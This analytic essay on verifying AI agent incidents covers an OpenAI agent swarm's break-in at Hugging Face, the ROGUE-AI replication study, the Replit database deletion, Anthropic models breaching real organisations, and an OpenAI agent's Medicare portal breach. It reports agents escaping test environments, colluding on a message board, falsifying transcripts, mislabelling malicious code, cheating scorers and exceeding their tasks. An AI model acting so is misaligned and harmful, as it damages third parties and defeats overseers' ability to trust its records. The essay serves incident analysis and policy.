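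The agents themselves were a more unusual threat to the evidence. Some had learned to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the substitutions were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July other OpenAI agents had gained control of the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the record in any important way, but they can't rule it out. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, since otherwise they are hard to reconcile.

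Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, including a summary that did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the model's analysis but doubt they would have detected any. The findings they checked by hand therefore deserve more confidence than the counts and anecdotes that depend on the model.

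The investigators took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, although it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An official accident investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

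The agreed scope excluded some subjects, including the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the root cause, could take weeks or months. OpenAI is still the only source on the role of training, and it says that some of its training had rewarded cheating. Because that is an admission, it deserves more weight than OpenAI's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack.

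### Who established what

The five component claims rest on different parties' evidence.

| Claim | Who established it | What still rests on OpenAI's logs |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Hugging Face, from its own records | Nothing essential |
| AI was involved | Hugging Face inferred it, and OpenAI admitted it after the records matched | Which models took part |
| The AI caused the break-in | Hugging Face's record of the intrusion, OpenAI's admission, and the transcripts that METR and Redwood read | How the agents got out of the test environment |
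| The agents acted without instruction | OpenAI, then METR and Redwood from the transcripts | The prompts and the agents' reasoning |
| Harm followed | Hugging Face, which had to rebuild systems and replace credentials | Some details of what the agents copied |

All five claims can count as confirmed, though the claim about instructions needs qualifying. OpenAI had told the agents to hack programs set up for the test, but nobody had told them to attack another company. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

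The accounts differ on two points.

| Point | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Refers to "the agent" and counts about 17,600 actions | Gave no number in its July statement | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Motive | To steal the test's solutions | To cheat by finding the solutions | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked |

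The difference in numbers comes from what each party could observe. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs the intruder's actions from the logs of a code sandbox the intruder had used. Such logs record actions, but don't necessarily show whether one agent or several hundred took them. METR and Redwood could count agents because they had a transcript for each. Their figure of 700 still depends on what counts as joining, and it may include agents that only supplied ideas or files.

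The disagreement about motive is more substantial. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the "flags", the secret strings that prove success in the test. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues therefore concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn about the scorer. Some agents may have had other aims. OpenAI reports that one of them read ten protected rows of a test dataset on Hugging Face.

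Both companies favoured the explanation about solutions, and Fortune (2026) repeated it in late July. Their agreement adds little support, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's postmortem and Hugging Face presented the motive as an inference. METR and Redwood's explanation is better supported because it rests on reasoning the agents wrote before they acted, though a chain of thought may not accurately describe why a model acts. An incident record could state the break-in as fact and attribute the account of the motive to METR and Redwood.

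### Treating a report as a causal claim

Few incidents get an independent investigation. When a company keeps its logs private, researchers can try to replicate the incident instead. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with their sources using ROGUE-AI, a system they built mainly to test what had caused the incidents.

ROGUE-AI treats a report as a claim with five parts: the agent's task, its environment, a hazard in that environment, the agent's action and the resulting harm. The hazard is whatever the report blames, such as a password left where the agent could find it. Software agents build two offline copies of the situation that differ only in whether the hazard is present. Models then attempt the same task in both copies, and ordinary code checks whether harm occurred, rather than relying on the agent's own account.

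The quantity of interest is the difference between two probabilities of harm:

*τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]*

Here *h* is the harm, *H* is the hazard and *¬H* is its absence. "Do" means that the experimenters set the hazard themselves instead of observing where it occurs. This matters because companies that leave passwords exposed may also give their agents riskier work, so comparing real companies would mix the two effects. If *τ* is above zero for a model, the hazard makes that model more likely to cause the harm.

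A replication needs a control, which is a copy without the hazard, because some tasks are dangerous anyway. Suppose an agent deletes data in 40% of sessions with the hazard and 35% without it. The harm has recurred, but the hazard accounts for only five percentage points, so the report's explanation is wrong.

Before testing any model, ROGUE-AI runs a deliberately reckless script in both copies, one with the hazard and one without. The script must cause harm only in the copy with the hazard. A second AI model, from a different company than the model that built the copy, checks that an agent doing the task normally would come across the hazard. The builders may fill gaps in the report with neutral details, but they may not add rules, pressure or hints, because these could change what the agent decides.

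### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of the company SaaStr. The user reported that he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live database.

The deletion and the agent's part in it therefore count as confirmed. The post also suggests that the deletion happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. But neither man's account shows how likely that arrangement was to cause the loss.

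In the rebuilt version, the agent works on a small application during a declared code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. A user reports that the search for company executives is broken. According to the project's instructions, testing and the live site share a database. The tests recreate the table of executives each time they run, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

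Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. If "about half" means 7 sessions out of 15, the difference between the two rates, *τ*, is about 47 percentage points. If the shared database made no difference, all seven losses would fall in the sessions that had it only about once in 300 times. The result is good evidence that a shared database can lead an agent to destroy live data.

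The figure of "about half" doesn't apply to every model. GPT-5.6-luna lost no data in 6 sessions, or in 60 further ones. GPT-5.6-sol lost none in 3 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost data in 1 of 3. Most of the losses must have come from the other two models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The same report would look well supported or unsupported depending on which model a researcher chose, and Wang and colleagues note that reports rarely name the model involved.

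The researchers also reran the deletion scenario in two finished products, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither product lost any data in its three sessions, and both models asked for permission because of the code freeze. This is encouraging for those products, but six sessions are too few to show that they are safe. Neither product is Replit's agent, so the result can't be used to judge whether the original report was accurate.

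The rebuild may differ from the original incident in whether the agent meant to change the database. Wang and colleagues say the original task seemed to need a database change, but in the rebuild the agent can destroy the records just by running tests. Deliberately changing a database during a freeze is a different mistake from not realising that tests will change it, and the two call for different safeguards.

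### How 89% and 51 failures fit together

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and report reproducing the harm in 89% of them. They also report that their five main models did not reproduce the harm in 51, or nearly half. The two figures come from different stages of the work.

In the main runs, each of the five current models usually had three sessions with the hazard. At least one session caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Researchers and software agents then looked at why the other 51 had failed. They tried older or weaker models on some and changed the setup of others, and 39 more reproduced, bringing the total to 96 (89%).

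| Result | Replications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the main runs, with a statistically clear difference from the control | 32 | 30% |
| Harm in the main runs, without a clear difference | 23 | 21% |
| Harm in the main runs, but no completed control session | 2 | 2% |
| Harm only with older or weaker models | 23 | 21% |
| Harm only in later rounds, mostly after changes to the setup | 16 | 15% |
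| No harm in any round | 12 | 11% |

A replication counts as successful if even one session causes harm, so the 89% success rate is higher than the chance that an agent will make the mistake in a given session. In the main runs, that chance was between 18% and 33%, depending on the model, and it was at most 1% in the controls. Running more sessions also makes success more likely. A mistake that occurs in 5% of sessions has a 54% chance of appearing at least once in 15 sessions and a 95% chance in 60.

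The 23 cases that could be reproduced only with older or weaker models may still be faithful to the original events, since the agents involved may well have run on models closer to these than to current ones. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, repeated an agent's mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency. Wang and colleagues conclude that such reports describe mistakes that current models no longer make.

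The changes to the setup are easier to criticise, because a researcher who keeps adjusting an experiment until it works may end up testing something else. To limit this risk, a change could only give the agent more time, restore a documented detail or remove something that was not in the report, and the control had to receive the same change. Three cases needed only more turns. Others depended on a feature of the product, such as a chat window that automatically loads images and thereby sends data to an attacker. Restoring such a detail reproduced 8 of the 11 cases that needed it.

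Some of the 32 clear results are weaker than others. In five, the control fails the check that it differs only in the hazard. In two, a malicious mail server copies every message, so any email the agent sends counts as harm and the result reflects the server more than the model. At least 25 of the 32 have neither problem. Those 25 are better evidence than the headline figure of 89% on the narrower question of whether the blamed cause makes current models cause the harm.

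### What zero in fifteen implies

If a model causes no harm in 15 sessions, its true rate of harm might still be well above zero. Wang and colleagues use a standard statistical range, the Wilson interval, to estimate how high the rate could be. When no session causes harm, the upper end of the 95% range is:

*upper bound = z² ÷ (n + z²)*

Here *n* is the number of sessions and *z* is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence, so *z*² is about 3.84. For 15 sessions, the bound is 3.84 ÷ 18.84, or about 20%. As a rough check, an agent that caused harm in 20% of sessions would get through 15 without harm about 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵), which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

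| Sessions without harm | Upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 60 | 6% |

The 15 sessions usually combine three from each of five models, so the 20% bound applies to the models' average rate. For any one model, three clean sessions leave a rate as high as 56% possible. The two finished products in the Replit test had six clean sessions between them, which leaves rates up to 39% possible. The 60 clean sessions with GPT-5.6-luna lower that limit to 6%, but even a 6% rate would matter to a company whose agents run hundreds of sessions a day.

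These bounds also apply only to the rebuilt situation. If the builder left out the detail that caused the original accident, a thousand sessions without a failure would not make the original report less likely to be true.

### Failed replications and true reports

A failed replication may be only weak evidence that a report is false. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the 12 cases that no model reproduced. When Wang and colleagues tried it with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model labeled the hidden request an attack and refused it. But Microsoft had acknowledged the flaw and fixed it, so the report was true.

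The reported deletion by Amazon's agent Kiro is less clear. Wang and colleagues never reproduced it in the version they built as a cloud-computing task, and GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 30 sessions of a separate version. These results would be weak evidence for Amazon in its dispute with the Financial Times, because the public accounts describe the command that deleted the environment but little of what came before it. Wang and colleagues had to guess the earlier conversation and the information the agent had received.

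Incident reports seldom include the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the output the agent saw just before the harmful step. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep much the same information for investigators, so a developer that published it would help both investigators and researchers trying to replicate the incident.

Different builders can also reach different results from the same record. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-sol to rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. Harm occurred about as often in the new versions (11 of 30 sessions) as in the old ones (11 of 33). But the old and new versions matched on whether the harm recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents. The overall rates are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one incident.

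### Successful replications and false reports

A successful replication has the opposite weakness, because it shows that something could happen but not that it did. Someone could build a copy of the editing server used for *The Challenge Sverige*, give an agent permission to delete files and watch it erase a season. That would make the original story more plausible to anyone who doubted that agents make such mistakes, but it would not show whether an agent was on the production company's server in October 2026.

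How much a successful replication should raise confidence in a report depends partly on how often false but plausible reports also reproduce. Wang and colleagues do not measure this, since they left out reports they could not verify. If true reports reproduced 89% of the time and false but plausible ones 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, and a successful replication would raise the probability that a report is true from 50% to only 56%.

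Replication is more useful when the event is already confirmed but its cause is uncertain. Masad had confirmed in a post that the agent deleted the data. The rebuild then showed that a shared database could produce such a loss, but not that it was the only cause or that the original agent deleted the data in the same way.

### Rebuilding part of the Hugging Face attack

Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the beginning of the Hugging Face attack. The break-in depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems that an offline test can't recreate, so they studied an earlier step, in which agents that could not finish their tasks began asking one another for help.

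In one experiment, 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in separate environments, each on a task that required a decryption key. Half received a note saying that their key had gone to another agent by mistake. A line in the configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule prohibited using it. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it, the first 62 seconds after the start. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of 70 agents posted.

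Even with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted. But those runs also included a sentence about scoring that does not appear in reports of the original incident and may have encouraged the agents to try harder.

The experiment supports one part of the investigators' explanation. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. This suggests that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, but hard tasks might differ from easy ones in other ways. In the rebuild, the researchers chose which agents would lack a key, and none of the 233 agents that had one opened the board in any of the runs.

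The agents in the rebuild asked for help but never received it, because no key was handed over. They also ran on a different company's model and had no internet access. The rebuild therefore can't show whether agents that coordinate this way would go on to attack another company. Testing that with the model that drove the original attack would require OpenAI's permission, because OpenAI has restricted access to it.

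## What a strict standard leaves out

Investigators and researchers can examine an incident only after someone discloses it. A database limited to confirmed incidents excludes false stories, such as the one about a drone that "killed" its operator, but it also excludes true events when the people who could confirm them choose to stay quiet.

### False records and missing records

In early September 2026 a strict standard would have excluded a true story about OpenAI. Reuters had reported that a swarm of the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. According to Fortune (2026), Reuters had strong circumstantial evidence that OpenAI knew. Unnamed employees said they had known about the swarm for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on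 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. The company later denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but the employees' complaint was about executives. If Reuters had waited for confirmation before publishing, OpenAI might never have given it.

A low bar lets in real events that aren't AI incidents, as well as events that never happened. In May 2026 the software behind the OECD's monitor, AIM, classed a temporary fault in ChatGPT and Codex as an AI incident, although its summary reported no harm beyond inconvenience (OECD, *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage*, 2026). Two months later, the software classed a worldwide outage of the same products as causing no harm under the OECD's definition (OECD, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services*, 2026). Atherton and McGregor exclude routine outages from AIID and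 warn editors not to treat the number of affected users as a substitute for harm.

### How high to set the bar

The right standard depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *F* the cost of accepting a false report and *M* the cost of missing a true one. Accepting the report is the better choice, on average, when:

*p × M > (1 − p) × F*, or equivalently *p > F ÷ (F + M)*

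The costs below are illustrative.

| Use | Worse error | Costs | Accept the report if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Missing a true incident | *M* is nine times *F* | 10% |
| Civil judgment | Neither | *M* equals *F* | 50% |
| Criminal conviction | Accepting a false one | *F* is nine times *M* | 90% |

For a public warning, missing a true incident usually matters more than issuing a false warning. An engineer who reads that an AI agent may have erased a television season might spend an hour checking her backups, which is worthwhile even if the story is false. The 42% probability estimated earlier for the Swedish case is high enough for a warning but too low for either kind of judgment. False warnings damage the companies they name and lead readers to ignore the next one. Labelling a claim "disputed" reduces that harm and keeps most of the benefit, so a database can accept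 weaker evidence if its labels are clear.

For a legal finding, accepting a false claim matters more, because a court can take away someone's money or freedom. Civil courts in many countries ask whether a claim is more likely than not, which in effect treats accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one as equally bad. Criminal courts require much stronger proof.

Both false and missing records affect a count of incidents. Ten of each leave the total correct but distort the breakdown by type, because companies can hide some kinds of incident more easily than others. An analyst can reduce the problem by adding up probabilities instead of records, so that a hundred reports, each with a 42% chance of being true, count as 42 incidents. This method still misses events that nobody reported. Anyone measuring a trend also needs to keep the standard of evidence constant, or a change in editing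 rules will look like a change in how often incidents happen.

### AIR's totals by route of disclosure

AIR, the registry of agent incidents, shows how strongly an incident count depends on the way events become public. Kumar and colleagues sorted its 487 records by how each event surfaced.

| Route | Records | Records with realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an observed attack or attempt) | 110 | 92 | 84% |
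| Safety failure (no attacker) | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure (a flaw or threat reported by researchers or a vendor) | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The overall 38% mainly reflects the mix of routes. If researchers had published another 199 responsible disclosures, with the same small share involving harm, the figure would have fallen to 27%, but the number of people harmed would hardly have changed.

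The same applies to the shares given earlier for the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Realized harm occurred in 24% of all these records, 22% of the high-confidence ones and 40% of those left after excluding the ten largest source websites. Those ten sites account for 170 of the 336 records but only 14 of the 81 with realized harm. A reader can therefore get a more alarming or more reassuring figure by choosing which records to count.

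### Why none of these is a failure rate

A failure rate and AIR's shares have different denominators:

*failure rate = sessions in which an agent caused harm ÷ all sessions*

*AIR's share = records with realized harm ÷ all records*

Incident records cannot show how often agents fail. An agent that books a thousand flights correctly produces no record, and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report safeguards that worked. AIR's 24% would be the same whether the world's agents had run a million sessions or a billion. The number of records is also a poor basis for a failure rate, because a campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, just like an accident with one victim. NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which Kumar and colleagues cite as a precedent, carries a similar warning that its reports cannot show how often events occur.

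Overlap between sources might seem to offer a way to estimate what is missing. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching and marking one group, catching a second, and seeing how many animals appear in both. For two lists of incidents, the calculation would be:

*estimated total = (events in list A × events in list B) ÷ events in both*

Lists of 100 and 80 events with 40 in common would give an estimated total of 200. But the method assumes that appearing on one list makes an event no more likely to appear on the other. The estimate would usually be too low, because famous incidents will be on both lists and incidents that everyone who knows about them keeps quiet will be on neither. Kumar and colleagues found 115 duplicates among their 602 candidates but rule out using them for such an estimate, because their sources overlap and were not a random sample.

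### Anthropic's three breaches

Developers can supply the missing denominator because they know how many sessions they ran. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its 30 July post about Claude's break-ins at three organisations, gives one. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 security-test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and that the three incidents involved six of them. That is about one run in 23,500.

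This failure rate applies to one set of tests, not to Claude in ordinary use. The models' task was to hack a fictional network, and they ran without their usual public safeguards. The numerator was also too low, because Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The worst of the three incidents involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. Unable to reach the fictional target, the model found a real company with the same name, took credentials and entered a live database with several hundred rows. In two of those runs, it acknowledged that the target looked real but reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*, the package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real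 systems downloaded it. An internal research model caused the third incident and stopped when it recognised that the system was real.

NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations noticed the intrusions at the time. Nobody outside could have reported them, so any record depended on Anthropic reading its own transcripts and publishing what it found. The break-ins can count as confirmed under the rule for admissions, but Anthropic did not name the organisations, so an editor cannot ask them what they lost.

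Anthropic acted quickly once it looked, but the earliest incident had been in its records since April. It halted its security tests on 23 July, identified the incidents on 24 July, told the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July.

### From event to public disclosure

The four best-documented cases of 2026 became public at very different speeds.

| Case | Event | First public disclosure | Delay |
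|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days from the start of the attack |
| Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Australian government, 23 September (24 September in Australia) | 97 days |
| Anthropic's breaches | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Gemini test | May | The Wall Street Journal, 18 September | 110 to 140 days |

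The ranges allow for any day in the month, because the public accounts don't give exact dates. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's role became public only on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

Hugging Face's case came to light quickly because the victim noticed the intruder. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who objected to OpenAI calling the episode a "partnership" when Hugging Face had found the intruder itself. That discovery also exposed other cases that might otherwise still be secret. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the attack.

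The table can include only incidents that became public. An incident from May that is still hidden has already stayed private longer than any delay shown, so an average of these four delays would understate how long AI incidents typically stay private.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, run by an agency called Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the fullest chronology of the breach. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

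OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between four and five in the morning on 19 June, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal, which researchers use for aggregated figures. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. Several outlets date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

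| Date in Australia | Who learned of the breach, and how |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented it during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline |
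| 17 September | The agency briefed advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services |
| 19 September | Gallagher's office told the prime minister's office, and the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute also learned of it |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it at a press conference in New York |

Of the 97 days, up to 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach, another 29 before it sent the email, and the last 14 before the public heard. OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a weak reason for telling the victim nothing, since Services Australia could have closed the flaw while OpenAI continued to investigate. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, largely conceded the point at a parliamentary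 hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

The victim was not eager to publish either. On 18 September, one of Gallagher's staff saw news reports that OpenAI now aimed to disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready to publish, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. The staff member asked whether the Medicare breach qualified. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, replied later that day that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". He had a reasonable motive, because his team was still checking the logs and repairing the portal. But during those days, the two organisations that knew most about the incident both had reasons to keep it quiet.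 If the twelve-day target had applied from 12 August, the public would have known by 28 August.

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Services Australia had noticed nothing in the twelve weeks before the email, which supports his view.

### What the Medicare evidence establishes

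The breach and the agent's part in it count as confirmed because OpenAI admitted both and Services Australia's testers found the flaw OpenAI had described. Under AIID's guide, actual unauthorised access through an AI system's actions is an incident, so the event would qualify even though the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor".

The claim that no patient's records leaked rests on two statements. OpenAI said its review had found no sign of access to such records, which outsiders can't check. The government said the portal held only aggregated statistics. The second statement is much more reassuring, because the government was in a good position to know what its own system held.

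OpenAI told the agency more than it told the public. Its email said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. The public statement quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* mentions only aggregate health statistics and internal file names, so someone relying on it wouldn't know that the agent had written to a government machine.

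Some headlines overstated the incident. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) names the whole insurance system, but Marles said that Medicare itself had not been compromised. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* refers to breached "websites" in the plural, although Marles had described the agent's contact with three other sites as "entirely normal". His description also needs some correction, because the released documents show that the agent had tried to obtain non-public data at one of the three.

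### What the law requires developers to report

OpenAI was following its own rules in the Medicare case. Kwon told the hearing that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions" and would support mandatory disclosure. Three laws elsewhere impose or will impose duties on developers.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Does the public see it? |
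|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | Within 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | No general duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | No general duty to publish |
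| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not individual reports, but an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar incidents at large developers | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |

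New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal review can delay the report. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery. Neither would have shortened the weeks when OpenAI had the Medicare evidence in its files but had not found it.

These laws also set a high threshold for harm. California's definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in ways that materially increase such a risk. The Medicare breach, in which an agent read file names on a statistics server, doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, so California's law probably wouldn't have covered it even if the server had been in the state. New York's definition is similar.

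OpenAI has signed the EU's code, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the German wiki case doesn't fit neatly into the code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. The Medicare case is closer to a security breach, but its impact was small, so whether it was serious is debatable. The three laws are therefore likely to miss the events that most need a duty to report, in which a model does something alarming but causes little damage and only the developer knows about it.

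New reporting duties will also change the statistics. Kumar and colleagues mention a public database of data breaches whose maintainers warn that legal requirements skew its contents. If New York's law leads companies to admit more incidents from 2027, a higher count that year won't by itself show that AI systems have become more dangerous.

### Whether a confidential report can confirm anything

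A report that only a regulator can read does not confirm an incident for a public database. Readers can't check it or tell whether the company admitted the event, denied responsibility or described something else. If an editor learns from a reliable source that a company filed a report, the editor can record the filing. It is some evidence that the company took the event seriously, but the report's contents remain unknown.

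That changes if the regulator states publicly that it examined a named event and found that an AI system caused it. Such a statement is an official finding even if the underlying file stays closed, whereas a statement that it has "received a report" is only an acknowledgement. An anonymised summary like California's can't confirm any single record, but it can show how much the public record misses. If a regulator received 40 reports in a year, each about a different event, and the databases held 10 incidents that met the same definition, at least 30 would be missing from the databases.

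Confidential reports also preserve evidence that may become public later. The Medicare emails were internal in September, but by late November they were public and showed when OpenAI's message arrived and how long it went unread. Without them, the chronology would have depended on the memories of people whose conduct a government taskforce was examining.

Secrecy may also encourage companies to report more candidly, since their mistakes wouldn't immediately become news. A sensible compromise would let the regulator keep the details confidential for a fixed period, then publish the event's date, the type of system, the harm and the regulator's own finding. The regulator could still keep victims anonymous and withhold security flaws until they were fixed.

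### Keeping a record up to date

The record for most of the cases above would have changed from month to month. An editor should therefore date every status, because "confirmed" on 24 September and "confirmed" on 23 November refer to different evidence. In its July post, Anthropic promised updates if any details changed. The company later found a fourth incident, which made "three incidents" inaccurate but not "three incidents, as of 30 July".

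For the Medicare breach, the changes might look like this.

| Date | New public evidence | Change to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | The government's announcement and OpenAI's statement | Break-in and AI involvement confirmed |
| 6 October | Kwon's testimony | OpenAI's knowledge of the breach since August confirmed |
| 23 November | The released emails and messages | Local date corrected to 19 June, test file added, and a note on the attempt to obtain data from the health institute |

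The AI Incident Database (AIID) already has some of the tools for this. Its editors can add dated notes about later developments, although Atherton and McGregor make these optional. For example, AIID has a record of a data breach involving ChatGPT and a New South Wales housing programme. The breach dates from 12 March 2025, and a note gives the date of the state's public disclosure as 6 October, almost seven months later. The page also links to a history of edits, so readers can see what changed.

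Atherton and McGregor tell editors to correct errors transparently and to leave a note if they change which event a record covers. Under their rule for conflicting or reversed reporting, when new evidence undermines a core premise, such as an earlier finding that a video was AI-generated, editors should stop adding the material or revise the record to show the doubt. They shouldn't keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it. If nothing supports the AI's involvement any longer, they may reclassify or remove the record.

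The first part of the rule suits *The Challenge Sverige*, whose record should stay in the database and show the dispute. Removing a record is harder to justify, even when the claim has been refuted, because the original articles remain online. Someone who searches for the drone that supposedly killed its operator and finds nothing may think the editors missed it and submit it again. To prevent this, the database could keep a short page marked "refuted", with the date and the evidence, and leave it out of its counts. AIID already redirects the address of a merged duplicate to the surviving record, so keeping a page for a withdrawn incident would be a small extension of its practice.

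Someone independent also needs to decide on corrections. AIR gives each record a permanent identifier and keeps a history of corrections. Kumar and colleagues planned a correction process independent of their employer, a security vendor, but it was not yet running when they froze their data in September 2026. A company that disputed its entry then would have had to appeal to the vendor's employees.
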